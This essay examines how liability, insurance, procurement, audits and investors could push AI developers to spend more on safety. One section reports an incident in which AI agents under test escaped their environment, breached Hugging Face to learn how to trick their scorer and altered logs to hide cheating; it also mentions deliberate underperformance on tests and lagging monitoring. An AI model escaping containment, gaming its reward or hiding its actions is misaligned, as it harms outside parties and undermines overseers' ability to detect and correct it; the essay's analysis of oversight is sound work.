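# Can Market Incentives Make AI Safer? Liability, Insurance, Procurement and Competition as Tools of Oversight

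## Why AI companies may spend too little on safety

Companies that train general-purpose AI models earn money by selling access to them. Market incentives for AI safety are the financial rewards and penalties these companies face depending on how safe their models are. A customer may pay more for a reliable model, a court may order damages, an insurer may raise a premium, or a government may refuse to buy. The costs of safety include staff and computing for tests before release, systems that monitor for misuse, and sales lost when a launch is delayed. Economists have a well-established account of when private incentives cover such costs and when they fall short, and most of it predates AI.

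Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), though the two companies have counted revenue differently. OpenAI's sales then levelled off, at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026), and its stock-market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

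### Who pays whom

A developer trains a model and sells the use of it to the public or to deployers, businesses that build the model into their products or operations. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model is a deployer, and its account holders are the end customers. Developers mostly charge by how much their models are used. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reviews the company's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Much of its revenue comes without long-term customer commitments, while its computing contracts can oblige it to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep releasing models that people want to use now.

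Some developers still depend heavily on investors, who provide money in return for a share of later profits. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Some investors are also suppliers, so when the developer grows they gain from both their stake and their sales to it. Google, which provides Anthropic with computing, was among the companies that invested another $26 billion alongside Anthropic's public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

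An insurer collects a premium from a developer or deployer and pays out when a covered loss occurs. An auditor charges a fee to examine a model or a company, and the company being examined often pays it. Governments buy AI as other large customers do, but they also write the rules. Third parties neither buy nor sell, and they receive no money unless a court or legislature grants it to them.

### Harm to customers, to outsiders and to everyone

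A bad model often hurts the customer who paid for it. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or placing orders) might wipe a company's records. Developers have good reason to care about this kind of harm, because customers have a contract and can take their business elsewhere. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point out that AI vendors have resorted to unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses without a cap) to keep their sales up.

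Other harms fall on identifiable outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people depicted in sexual images made with AI without their consent. Companies can be outsiders too. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that the group succeeded in a few cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also mentions the episode. Victims like these may be able to sue somebody, but they may have no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel.

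AI could also cause catastrophic harm to very many people at once, for instance through a weapon that a model helped to design or a system that escapes human control. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. According to Franzen, it also warned that a severe enough incident could exceed even the insurance industry's ability to cover the damage.

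Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller explains the idea with a noisy bakery. The customers would all prefer a town with quiet bakeries, but a bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can sell cheaper bread, and one loaf makes no difference to the noise, so they buy the cheap bread. If the noise affects only a handful of neighbours, the bakery can compensate them, or somebody who minds noise less can move in. Miller then describes progressively harder cases. Smoke over a whole city affects too many people for bargaining, though a city government can measure the air and set limits. Global pollution requires agreement between countries. If the benefits come now and the damage much later, politicians also have little reason to act. In the hardest case, people cannot even agree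 whether the pollution is harmful, and Miller places the risk of human extinction from AI there. His comparison is useful even to a reader who thinks extinction far-fetched, because more ordinary AI harms resemble the easier cases.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's equivalent filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks the public faces, and he wants a second kind of prospectus that would cover them. His description is fair, but a prospectus exists to warn shareholders, so it covers catastrophes mainly in terms of their effects on Anthropic's business.

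### A $100 million example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can buy a $100 million safety measure that lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by two percentage points. On average, the measure prevents $200 million of harm (2% of $10 billion), twice what it costs, so it is worth buying from society's point of view.

Suppose the developer expects to bear a fifth of the harm, through damages and lost business, while the rest falls on people who never recover their losses. Its own expected saving is then a fifth of $200 million, or $40 million. That is less than the $100 million it would have to spend, so it declines. To break even, it would need to expect to bear half of the harm.

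The developer has made no mistake here, and it could easily afford the measure. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 were $8.95 billion, according to Franzen's summary, or about ninety times the cost of the measure. The same reasoning can also justify not spending on safety. If the measure cost $300 million, society would be worse off for it too. "Too little" means less than the avoided harm would justify, so a company can spend enough without doing everything possible.

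The developer's share depends a good deal on who gets hurt. If the whole $10 billion fell on customers who understood the risk beforehand, they would pay less for the model or insist on an indemnity, so the developer would bear nearly all of it. Outsiders can increase that share only if they can trace the harm and win in court. In a catastrophe, the damages may be more than any company could pay, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

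One assumption in the example is generous to the developer's refusal. It has the company caring only about averages, when many companies dislike uncertainty as such. Moreira Tomei and colleagues put this into a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

E(X) is the company's average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the possible returns scatter around that average), and λ is how much the company dislikes the scatter. If the measure cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1%, the standard deviation of the developer's possible $2 billion loss falls from about $341 million to about $199 million. The measure is then worth $40 million plus λ times $142 million to the developer, so a developer that dislikes risk enough, with λ above roughly 0.42, would buy it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think firms usually err in the other direction, because enthusiasm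 for AI may lead them to underestimate both the scatter and their own dislike of it. E(X) and σ(X) also cover only the company's own losses, so they leave out the $8 billion that falls on other people.

### Safety knowledge that rivals can copy

Many safety measures are ideas, such as a better way to test a model for dangerous skills, and this further weakens a developer's financial case for funding them. Published research is close to what economists call a public good, something one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from using. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, likens safety research to basic science, with high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and concludes that these are conditions for underinvestment.

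Suppose four rivals each face the same risk and can copy the $100 million measure for free. Society now gains $1 billion, but the developer that paid for the work still gains $40 million. If it kept the method secret, the four rivals' models would stay as dangerous as before.

One company's accident can also damage the reputation of others. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. A developer that pays to prevent an accident therefore also protects its competitors, who pay nothing for that protection.

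A company's incentive to invest in safety may also depend on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, for both industry profit and market welfare, because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates for others. This result is theoretical and not based on measurements of actual companies, but it is a useful warning against treating the AI industry as a single spender, since the businesses that deploy a model may have a stronger motive to make it safe while its developer has better tools for doing so.

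### What buyers and insurers cannot see

So far everyone in the example has known the numbers, but in practice the developer knows much more than the people it deals with, which economists call information asymmetry. Bengio and colleagues list some of what developers know and outsiders often do not, including the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and independent researchers can hardly build their own frontier model to check, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security. Still, a bank that cannot tell a careful developer's model from a careless one's will pay the same for both, so the careful developer cannot earn back its $100 million.

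Insurance can suffer from adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, when insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose two developers each want cover against a $1 billion loss, and one has a 1% chance of suffering it while the other has a 5% chance. Their expected losses are $10 million and $50 million, but an insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge both $30 million. The careful developer decides this is too expensive and leaves, so the insurer has to raise the premium to $50 million to cover the risky developer's expected loss. Adverse selection can also undermine a safety certificate if careless firms can get one as easily as careful firms.

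The other form, moral hazard, arises after the sale. People take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. If an insurer covers the developer's fifth of the harm and charges a flat premium, the developer's gain from the safety measure drops from $40 million to nothing. Similarly, a deployer can have less reason to check what an agent is doing when the developer has given it an unlimited indemnity against any resulting losses.

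More disclosure would help with these problems up to a point, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. No developer today could honestly put a figure like "two percentage points" on a safety measure and expect an insurer to rely on it. This is why Moreira Tomei and colleagues define the market failure in AI more broadly than textbooks do, including companies' failure to measure and reduce the costs that fall on themselves as well as the failure to price externalities.

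### The account in the *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, and the difficulty of designing and coordinating institutions. Its central point about market failures is that many AI harms are externalities: they fall on third parties, and private companies have less reason to prevent them when they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

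Pressure to move fast may also lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. A company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset may face the same trade-off with other governments. Economists' models of such races give mixed results. Anthropic has warned investors that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, and that its own approach may then leave some risks in place, NDTV Profit reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a statement that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

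It is also unclear who is liable. Responsibility for a harm may be spread over the developer, the firm that built the application, the deployer and the user, and a victim trying to trace the harm to a particular design choice lacks access to the full record of how the developer managed the risk. Bengio and colleagues expect agents that work with less human supervision to add to the uncertainty. In the example, the developer cannot know whether its share is a fifth, a half or a twentieth.

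The *International AI Safety Report* says that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between what companies gain and what society needs, but it does not estimate the size of the shortfall. By design, it also makes no policy recommendations. The report is therefore good support for the claim that the mechanisms exist, but much weaker support for any claim about how far a particular developer underspends.

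### Which number each tool changes

The developer in the example buys the measure when

share of harm borne × fall in probability × size of harm + extra revenue ≥ cost

With the numbers above, that is $40 million plus extra revenue, compared with $100 million. Before counting the extra revenue, the developer is $60 million short. Each tool in the table addresses a different part of this gap.

| Tool | What it changes | What it could do in the example |
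|---|---|---|
| Liability | The share of the harm that the developer bears | Raise the share from a fifth to a half, which closes the gap |
| Insurance | The yearly cost of carrying the risk | Turn a remote loss into a regular bill, and take about $40 million off the bill for a developer that adopts the measure |
| Customers and governments as buyers | The price the developer receives | Add $60 million in revenue for a safer model |
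| Audits | What buyers, insurers and courts can see | Add no money directly, but let others tell who has adopted the measure |

The tools can be combined. A developer that bears 35% of the harm and earns an extra $30 million from cautious customers also breaks even. The tools also depend on one another. Insurance alone leaves the developer's share of the harm at a fifth, so even a perfectly priced premium offers a discount of only about $40 million, and a larger discount requires more liability. The discount and the higher price both depend on an auditor checking that the measure is in place, and the audit affects the developer's finances only if a buyer, insurer or court acts on it.

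Governments can also make the measure a condition of selling in their market at all. The developer then weighs the $100 million cost against everything it earns there, and the share of the harm it bears hardly matters to the decision.

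## Is controlling AI a design problem like building it?

Liability, insurance, procurement and competition can make AI safer only if somebody finds out how safe a model is and acts on it. Some researchers see this oversight as engineering work that too few people have done. They think people can specify, build, test and improve oversight systems just as they do AI models, and that oversight lags behind the models because it has received less money and talent.

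*Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that AI governance needs new inventions, because governments must be able to measure a problem before they can regulate it, and a good practice must be cheap and easy to copy before it can become standard. The paper's example is methane, which oil and gas operations leaked in massive amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for the fossil fuels it imports. The paper calls this work "significantly neglected" and urges people with strong technical skills to take it up.

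Cheaper safety measures would also close the gap in the earlier example. If engineers cut the cost of the measure from $100 million to $40 million, the developer would break even without any new law or extra revenue.

### The parts of a control loop

Engineers call a system that corrects itself a control loop. A thermostat has a goal (20°C), a measurement (the thermometer reading), a comparison (the room is two degrees too cold) and a correction (the boiler comes on). The loop also has a delay, because the radiators take time to warm the room. If the delay is long enough, the heat may arrive after the sun has already warmed the room, and the correction then makes the room too hot.

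| Part of the loop | Building a model | Overseeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Higher scores and more sales | Less harm at an acceptable cost, which people define differently |
| Measurement | Benchmarks (standard tests), usage and revenue | Safety tests, monitoring, audits and incident reports |
| Comparison | The previous model and rivals' models | A law, a contract or the company's own policy, if one covers the case |
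| Correction | More training, or a different design | A repair, a pause, a fine or damages |
| Delay | Often hours or days for a benchmark score | Minutes for an automated alarm, years for a lawsuit |

Customers give developers a reason to keep making their models more capable. A developer that improves its model's coding can see the new benchmark score almost at once, and if customers agree that the model is better, they use it more and pay more. But the developer receives no similar payment for preventing an accident.

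Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, finds that almost all leading frontier developers report results on capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. They report few results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety, fairness and factual accuracy. According to AI News, most entries in the chapter's table of these benchmarks are empty. There were published results on more than two of the benchmarks for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and most models had none for fairness, security or human agency.

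A developer with an empty entry may have run the test and kept the result private, but the effect on a customer or an insurer is much the same. Developers are also disclosing less overall. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they reveal about matters such as training data and computing, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025.

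Incident counts are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but Stanford HAI cautions that the database's human editors work slowly and that it leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. A second database, which the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) fills automatically from news in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Neither database measures how much people used AI over the same period, so a rise could mean that systems became more dangerous, that people used them more or that journalists reported more incidents.

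### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. The announcements about training come from OpenAI.

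| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
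| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |

The first failure was that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. The alert came on 19 July, eight days after the start of the peak. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, but it was the one that stopped the attack, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach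 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days after the disclosure, the public knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out.

Working out why it had happened took even longer. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Five weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers when they attacked, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters for the correction, because a company that believed the first account might only guard its answer sheets better.

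OpenAI did act firmly once it knew. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate halt to the riskiest uses of its frontier models in research. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements. Competition from rivals could deter it from repeating such pauses.

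OpenAI also redesigned its monitoring, which provides some good evidence that controlling AI is a design problem. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. With a target delay and an estimated computing overhead, engineers can work on improving oversight as they would a slow or expensive model.

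However, the 30 minutes begin only once the system has noticed something. In July, OpenAI needed about a day after the alert to identify the culprit. Most of the damage happened in the eight days before the alert, and a faster response to alerts would not have shortened that period. Shortening it depends on whether the new detectors catch what the old ones missed, which an outsider cannot judge from the target. OpenAI also ran the monitoring, set the target and made the decision to pause. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood carried out a review, but it covered only 7 to 13 July, and the arrangement raises the usual questions about auditors whom the developer chooses.

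### What economists know about delegation

Economists have studied oversight for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows more about the work. The agent can be a person, a company or an AI system. AI involves a chain of these relationships, since the public relies on a government to supervise developers, and developers rely on their models to do what they were built for. The relationship between developers and their models failed in July. Liability and insurance act on the developer's part of this chain.

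*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a developer specifies for an AI system to an employment contract. Both are incomplete, because nobody can write down the right behaviour for every situation. Suppose a restaurant manager tells a new cook to get the orders out faster. The contract may not mention undercooked chicken, but the cook knows that the law forbids serving it and that the customers and the manager would object. An AI system that learns only from a reward for speed lacks this knowledge. The paper therefore proposes research into AI that could fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around a contract.

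The same point applies to the contracts and laws that bind developers. No statute or insurance policy can list every way a model might cause harm, so the "specify" step in the designers' plan will always be unfinished, and somebody needs the authority to fill the gaps later. It also helps if outsiders can read the original instructions. OpenAI's report on the July breach left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini points out, so readers cannot tell what the agents were forbidden to do.

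Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied in 1991 what happens when a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, an engineer might have ten days to divide between making a model faster, which is easy to time, and looking for dangerous faults, which is hard to score. The first five days on either task are worth $10,000 each to the company, and further days on that task are worth $4,000 each. On a flat salary, the engineer is happy to split the time evenly as the company asks, and produces $100,000 of value. The company then offers a bonus of $1,000 for each day of work on speed. The engineer now spends all ten days on speed, which produces only $70,000 of value. After paying $10,000 in bonuses, the company is $40,000 worse off than it was without them.

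Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage even when it can measure part of the job. It can also give the tasks to different people, for example by setting up a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. Their result suggests that companies neglect oversight partly because of incentives. Benchmarks and sales reward capability work strongly, so money and talent would tend to go there even if everyone at the company cared about safety. This supports the designers' call for better measurement, but it also means funding a few more safety researchers may achieve little unless the rewards change.

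### Prices as feedback

Some electricity markets use prices both to measure demand and to correct it. Thermostats, water heaters and car chargers submit bids, and the market sets a new price every few minutes. When too many devices draw power, the price rises, and some of them cut back according to their owners' preferences. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, those who paid the real-time price saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%. The local line's capacity limit varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts during the trial.

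By contrast, testing a model once before release gives the developer feedback only once. An insurance premium that rose after every near miss would be closer to the electricity market, because the developer would keep getting feedback for as long as the model was in use.

The comparison with the electricity market has limits. A meter records each household's electricity use exactly, whereas AI harms often go unrecorded, and the people harmed have no way to bid. The market also kept demand below a limit on the line that came from outside the market. For AI, a government or some other body would have to set the limit and revise it as models change.

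### Where the analogy strains

Better measurement doesn't settle what the goal should be. Customers who disagree about what makes a good chatbot can buy different ones, but they all have to live under the same oversight. The aims of oversight can also conflict. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and it finds no framework for choosing between these aims. A designer can reply that people don't need to agree on everything to start. Hardly anyone wants an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, so a monitor for that is worth building while the arguments about fairness continue. A sympathetic regulator might find that reply convincing for the worst harms but object that it leaves out much of what regulators do.

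Once people reward a measure, it can stop measuring what they care about. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, so a model can excel at the tests without becoming safer in use. Some evidence suggests that good scores can overstate safety. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the safety benchmark AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. The designers' answer is to keep replacing the tests and to check the scores against what happens in use. Measuring AI safety therefore takes continual redesign, whereas a satellite can look for methane in the same way for years.

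Unlike methane measured by satellite, an AI system can act to hide what it has done. In July, some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions to hide what the scorer might treat as cheating. A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, though it can't show a skill it doesn't have. A high score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore good evidence that a model has them, while a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't. This is a problem for regulators, who need to rely on low scores before approving a release. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors also face concealment, and they have developed surprise inspections, independent records and penalties to deal with it. Those methods should work fairly well on companies, but it is less certain that they will work on AI systems that operate much faster than their supervisors.

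Supervision may become faster and cheaper if AI does more of it. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will make some compliance work cheaper. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it. This would spare companies the cost of a premature rule, but a danger could arrive before the tools do, when the rule meant to address it is not yet in force.

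Controlling AI differs most from building it when failures cannot be undone. Developers learn by trying things, and a failed training run wastes time and money. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while a system runs, from oversight, which mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. A bank that discovers a fraud late can sometimes reverse the payment. For irreversible harms, Manheim and Homewood think that review after the event is not enough, and they add that companies have reasons to hide failures or not to look hard for them. Damages and fines also come after the event, and they make a company careful beforehand only if it expects to pay them.

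Manheim and Homewood propose that developers design supervision while they are still planning the system. A developer would list each risk, the method for handling it, the conditions that method needs and the ways it could fail, and would revisit the list whenever people start using the system differently. A self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain needs a new plan if it starts carrying children on their own. Manheim and Homewood also accept that no existing method of supervision is good enough for some systems. Designing the supervision better doesn't help there, and the developer is left to decide whether to deploy the system at all.

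## The case that customers and investors will pay for safety

Moreira Tomei and colleagues believe that customers' self-interest can make developers more cautious in deciding whether a system is safe enough to sell. They argue that many companies hold back from AI because they can't tell what might go wrong or what it would cost them. A developer that reduces this uncertainty can therefore win customers and capital that its rivals can't, which gives the rivals a reason to copy it. They present market forces as an addition to regulation and don't claim that markets alone would protect society.

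This pressure comes from four groups. Insurers charge more for risky systems, auditors check developers' claims, large buyers set conditions for their suppliers (procurement), and investors investigate companies before investing (due diligence). The paper gives the example of Zoom, the video-call company, which faced questions about its weak encryption when its use surged during the pandemic. Zoom hired two outside security firms and introduced end-to-end encryption. The example is less clear-cut than the paper suggests, because the US Federal Trade Commission also accused Zoom of misleading users about encryption, and Zoom settled in November 2020.

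### Two vendors with the same average return

The paper's formula, RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X), values an investment at its average return minus a penalty for risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank is choosing between two AI vendors, and one year in twenty goes badly.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's gain in a normal year | $10.2 million | $11 million |
| Bank's gain in a bad year | $6.2 million | −$9 million |
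| Average, E(X) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation, σ(X) | $0.87 million | $4.36 million |
| Risk-adjusted value if λ = 0.5 | $9.56 million | $7.82 million |

The bank should be willing to pay about $1.7 million a year more for vendor A than for vendor B. But in nineteen years out of twenty it would earn $800,000 more with vendor B, so a bank that judged the two by a short trial would probably pick the riskier vendor.

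Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that missing information can change λ itself, making buyers too timid or too bold. If secrecy raised the bank's λ from 0.5 to 0.82, the bank would pay $2.9 million extra for vendor A. If both vendors then published more and λ returned to 0.5, the bank would buy more readily from either, but it would pay only $1.7 million extra for vendor A. Disclosure could therefore speed up AI adoption without increasing the reward for being the safest vendor.

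The premium disappears altogether if the bank can't tell which vendor is riskier.

### What developers would disclose

As a remedy, the paper proposes that developers report the same facts in the same form across seven areas, so that buyers, insurers and investors without AI expertise can compare them.

| Area | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Where the training data came from, who labelled it and how, how long the company keeps personal data, and any breaches |
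| Energy | How efficiently the data centres use power, and how much of it is renewable |
| Computing | Quarterly spending on each stage of training, on safety work and on running models for customers |
| Intended behaviour | How the model should behave, and the training methods meant to achieve that |
| Interpretability | Methods for explaining the model's outputs, and known biases |
| Open-source practices | Code and data released, licences, and possible harmful uses |
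| Adversarial testing | How often and how widely testers tried to make the model fail, and what they found |

Developers may object that this would give away trade secrets. Moreira Tomei and colleagues answer that drug companies tell investors about their trial methods and regulatory progress while protecting their drugs with patents. They would ask less of start-ups, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turned a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. They also want to avoid the inconsistent measures used by environmental and social investment funds, which made it easy for companies to look better than they were.

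The list would help a buyer, but most of it describes what a developer does, not how often its models cause losses. The bank would probably learn more from the error rates and incident reports that the paper suggests elsewhere. Spending on safety is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). A rival that reported 3% might be less careful, or might just define safety work more narrowly.

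### What buyers can put in a contract

Large companies already check software vendors before buying. The buyer's security team sends a questionnaire, sometimes with hundreds of questions, about who can access customer data, how fast the vendor fixes flaws and when it tells customers about a breach. For an AI agent, the team could also ask which actions the agent can take without approval and how the vendor tested it.

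The vendor's answers matter more once the contract makes them warranties, which are promises that particular statements are true. If one proves false, the buyer can claim damages or perhaps end the contract. With an indemnity, the vendor agrees to pay for specified losses even if it broke no other promise.

Software contracts usually cap what the vendor can owe, often at about a year's fees. If the bank pays vendor B $3 million a year and a bad year leaves the bank $20 million worse off than a normal one, the bank would absorb $17 million under such a cap. Moreira Tomei and colleagues mention unlimited indemnities, but the best-known ones, from companies such as Google and Microsoft, cover copyright claims, so they are poor evidence that a vendor would pay for an agent's mistakes.

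Large customers can also demand much more from AI developers than small firms that accept the standard terms online. Two business customers, for example, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### The precedent of SOC 2

A shared certificate saves every buyer from repeating the same checks. Software vendors have had something close to this since the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 reports around 2010. An independent accounting firm examines the vendor's security controls and, if the vendor wishes, its controls over areas such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three months to a year.

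No general US law makes software companies obtain a SOC 2 report. The reports spread because large customers asked for them, and start-ups found it hard to close big sales without one. This is good evidence that buyers can create a standard on their own. Customers' demands also led many young companies to adopt basic security practices early, such as cutting off former employees' access, keeping logs and reviewing changes to their code.

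It's much harder to show that SOC 2 reduced breaches, since companies that seek a report differ from those that don't. The vendor chooses which systems the report covers and describes its own controls, and the accountants check that it follows them. Okta, which manages logins for thousands of companies, had SOC 2 reports when hackers got into its customer-support system in 2023 and stole files that let them hijack some customers' sessions.

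The bank can learn from an AI developer's SOC 2 report how the developer protects data, but not whether its agent will follow instructions. The newer international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, is more relevant because it covers how a company manages AI risks. But certification applies to the company's processes, and a well-run process can still produce a model that fails in a way nobody tested for.

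### What investors ask and what they can do

Moreira Tomei and colleagues hope that due diligence will direct capital to safer developers. They calculate that 1% of the money held by hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds is about $330 billion, whereas the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two sums are not comparable. Investors expect a return, and much safety research benefits rivals as much as the company that paid for it.

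Their example of investor pressure is BP, which paid $65 billion in clean-up and legal costs after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and lost 55% of its market value. They credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more and helping to move it towards spending $5 billion a year on cleaner energy. But BP cut those plans sharply in February 2025, after an activist investor had built a stake and pressed for better returns. Cleaner energy is also different from safer drilling. Investors had good reason to fear another spill, but they also wanted profits, which mattered more in BP's decision on clean energy.

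By December 2026, only one of the two leading developers, Anthropic, had published a prospectus. It did so on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed a confidential draft (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), and its risk factors remain private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 because the company was focusing on safety concerns, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

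Wang and Soni reviewed a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In it, the company said it believes "the market will reward" building safe systems, which is the same argument Moreira Tomei and colleagues make. It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that its models' awareness of being tested limits its ability to assess their safety. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, so an investor would have had almost no information for working out whether safety pays.

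Investors bought the shares eagerly despite the long list of dangers. Anthropic sold them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price alone doesn't show what buyers thought of the company's safety work. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

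The new shareholders have little say over how much Anthropic spends on safety. Mowshowitz explains that a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must trust the founders. The arrangement also stops shareholders from forcing the company to cut its safety budget. At OpenAI in 2023, safety-minded directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after staff and investors objected. Those directors then lost their seats, and a paper covered by Fortune (2026) argues that they harmed both the investors and their own mission.

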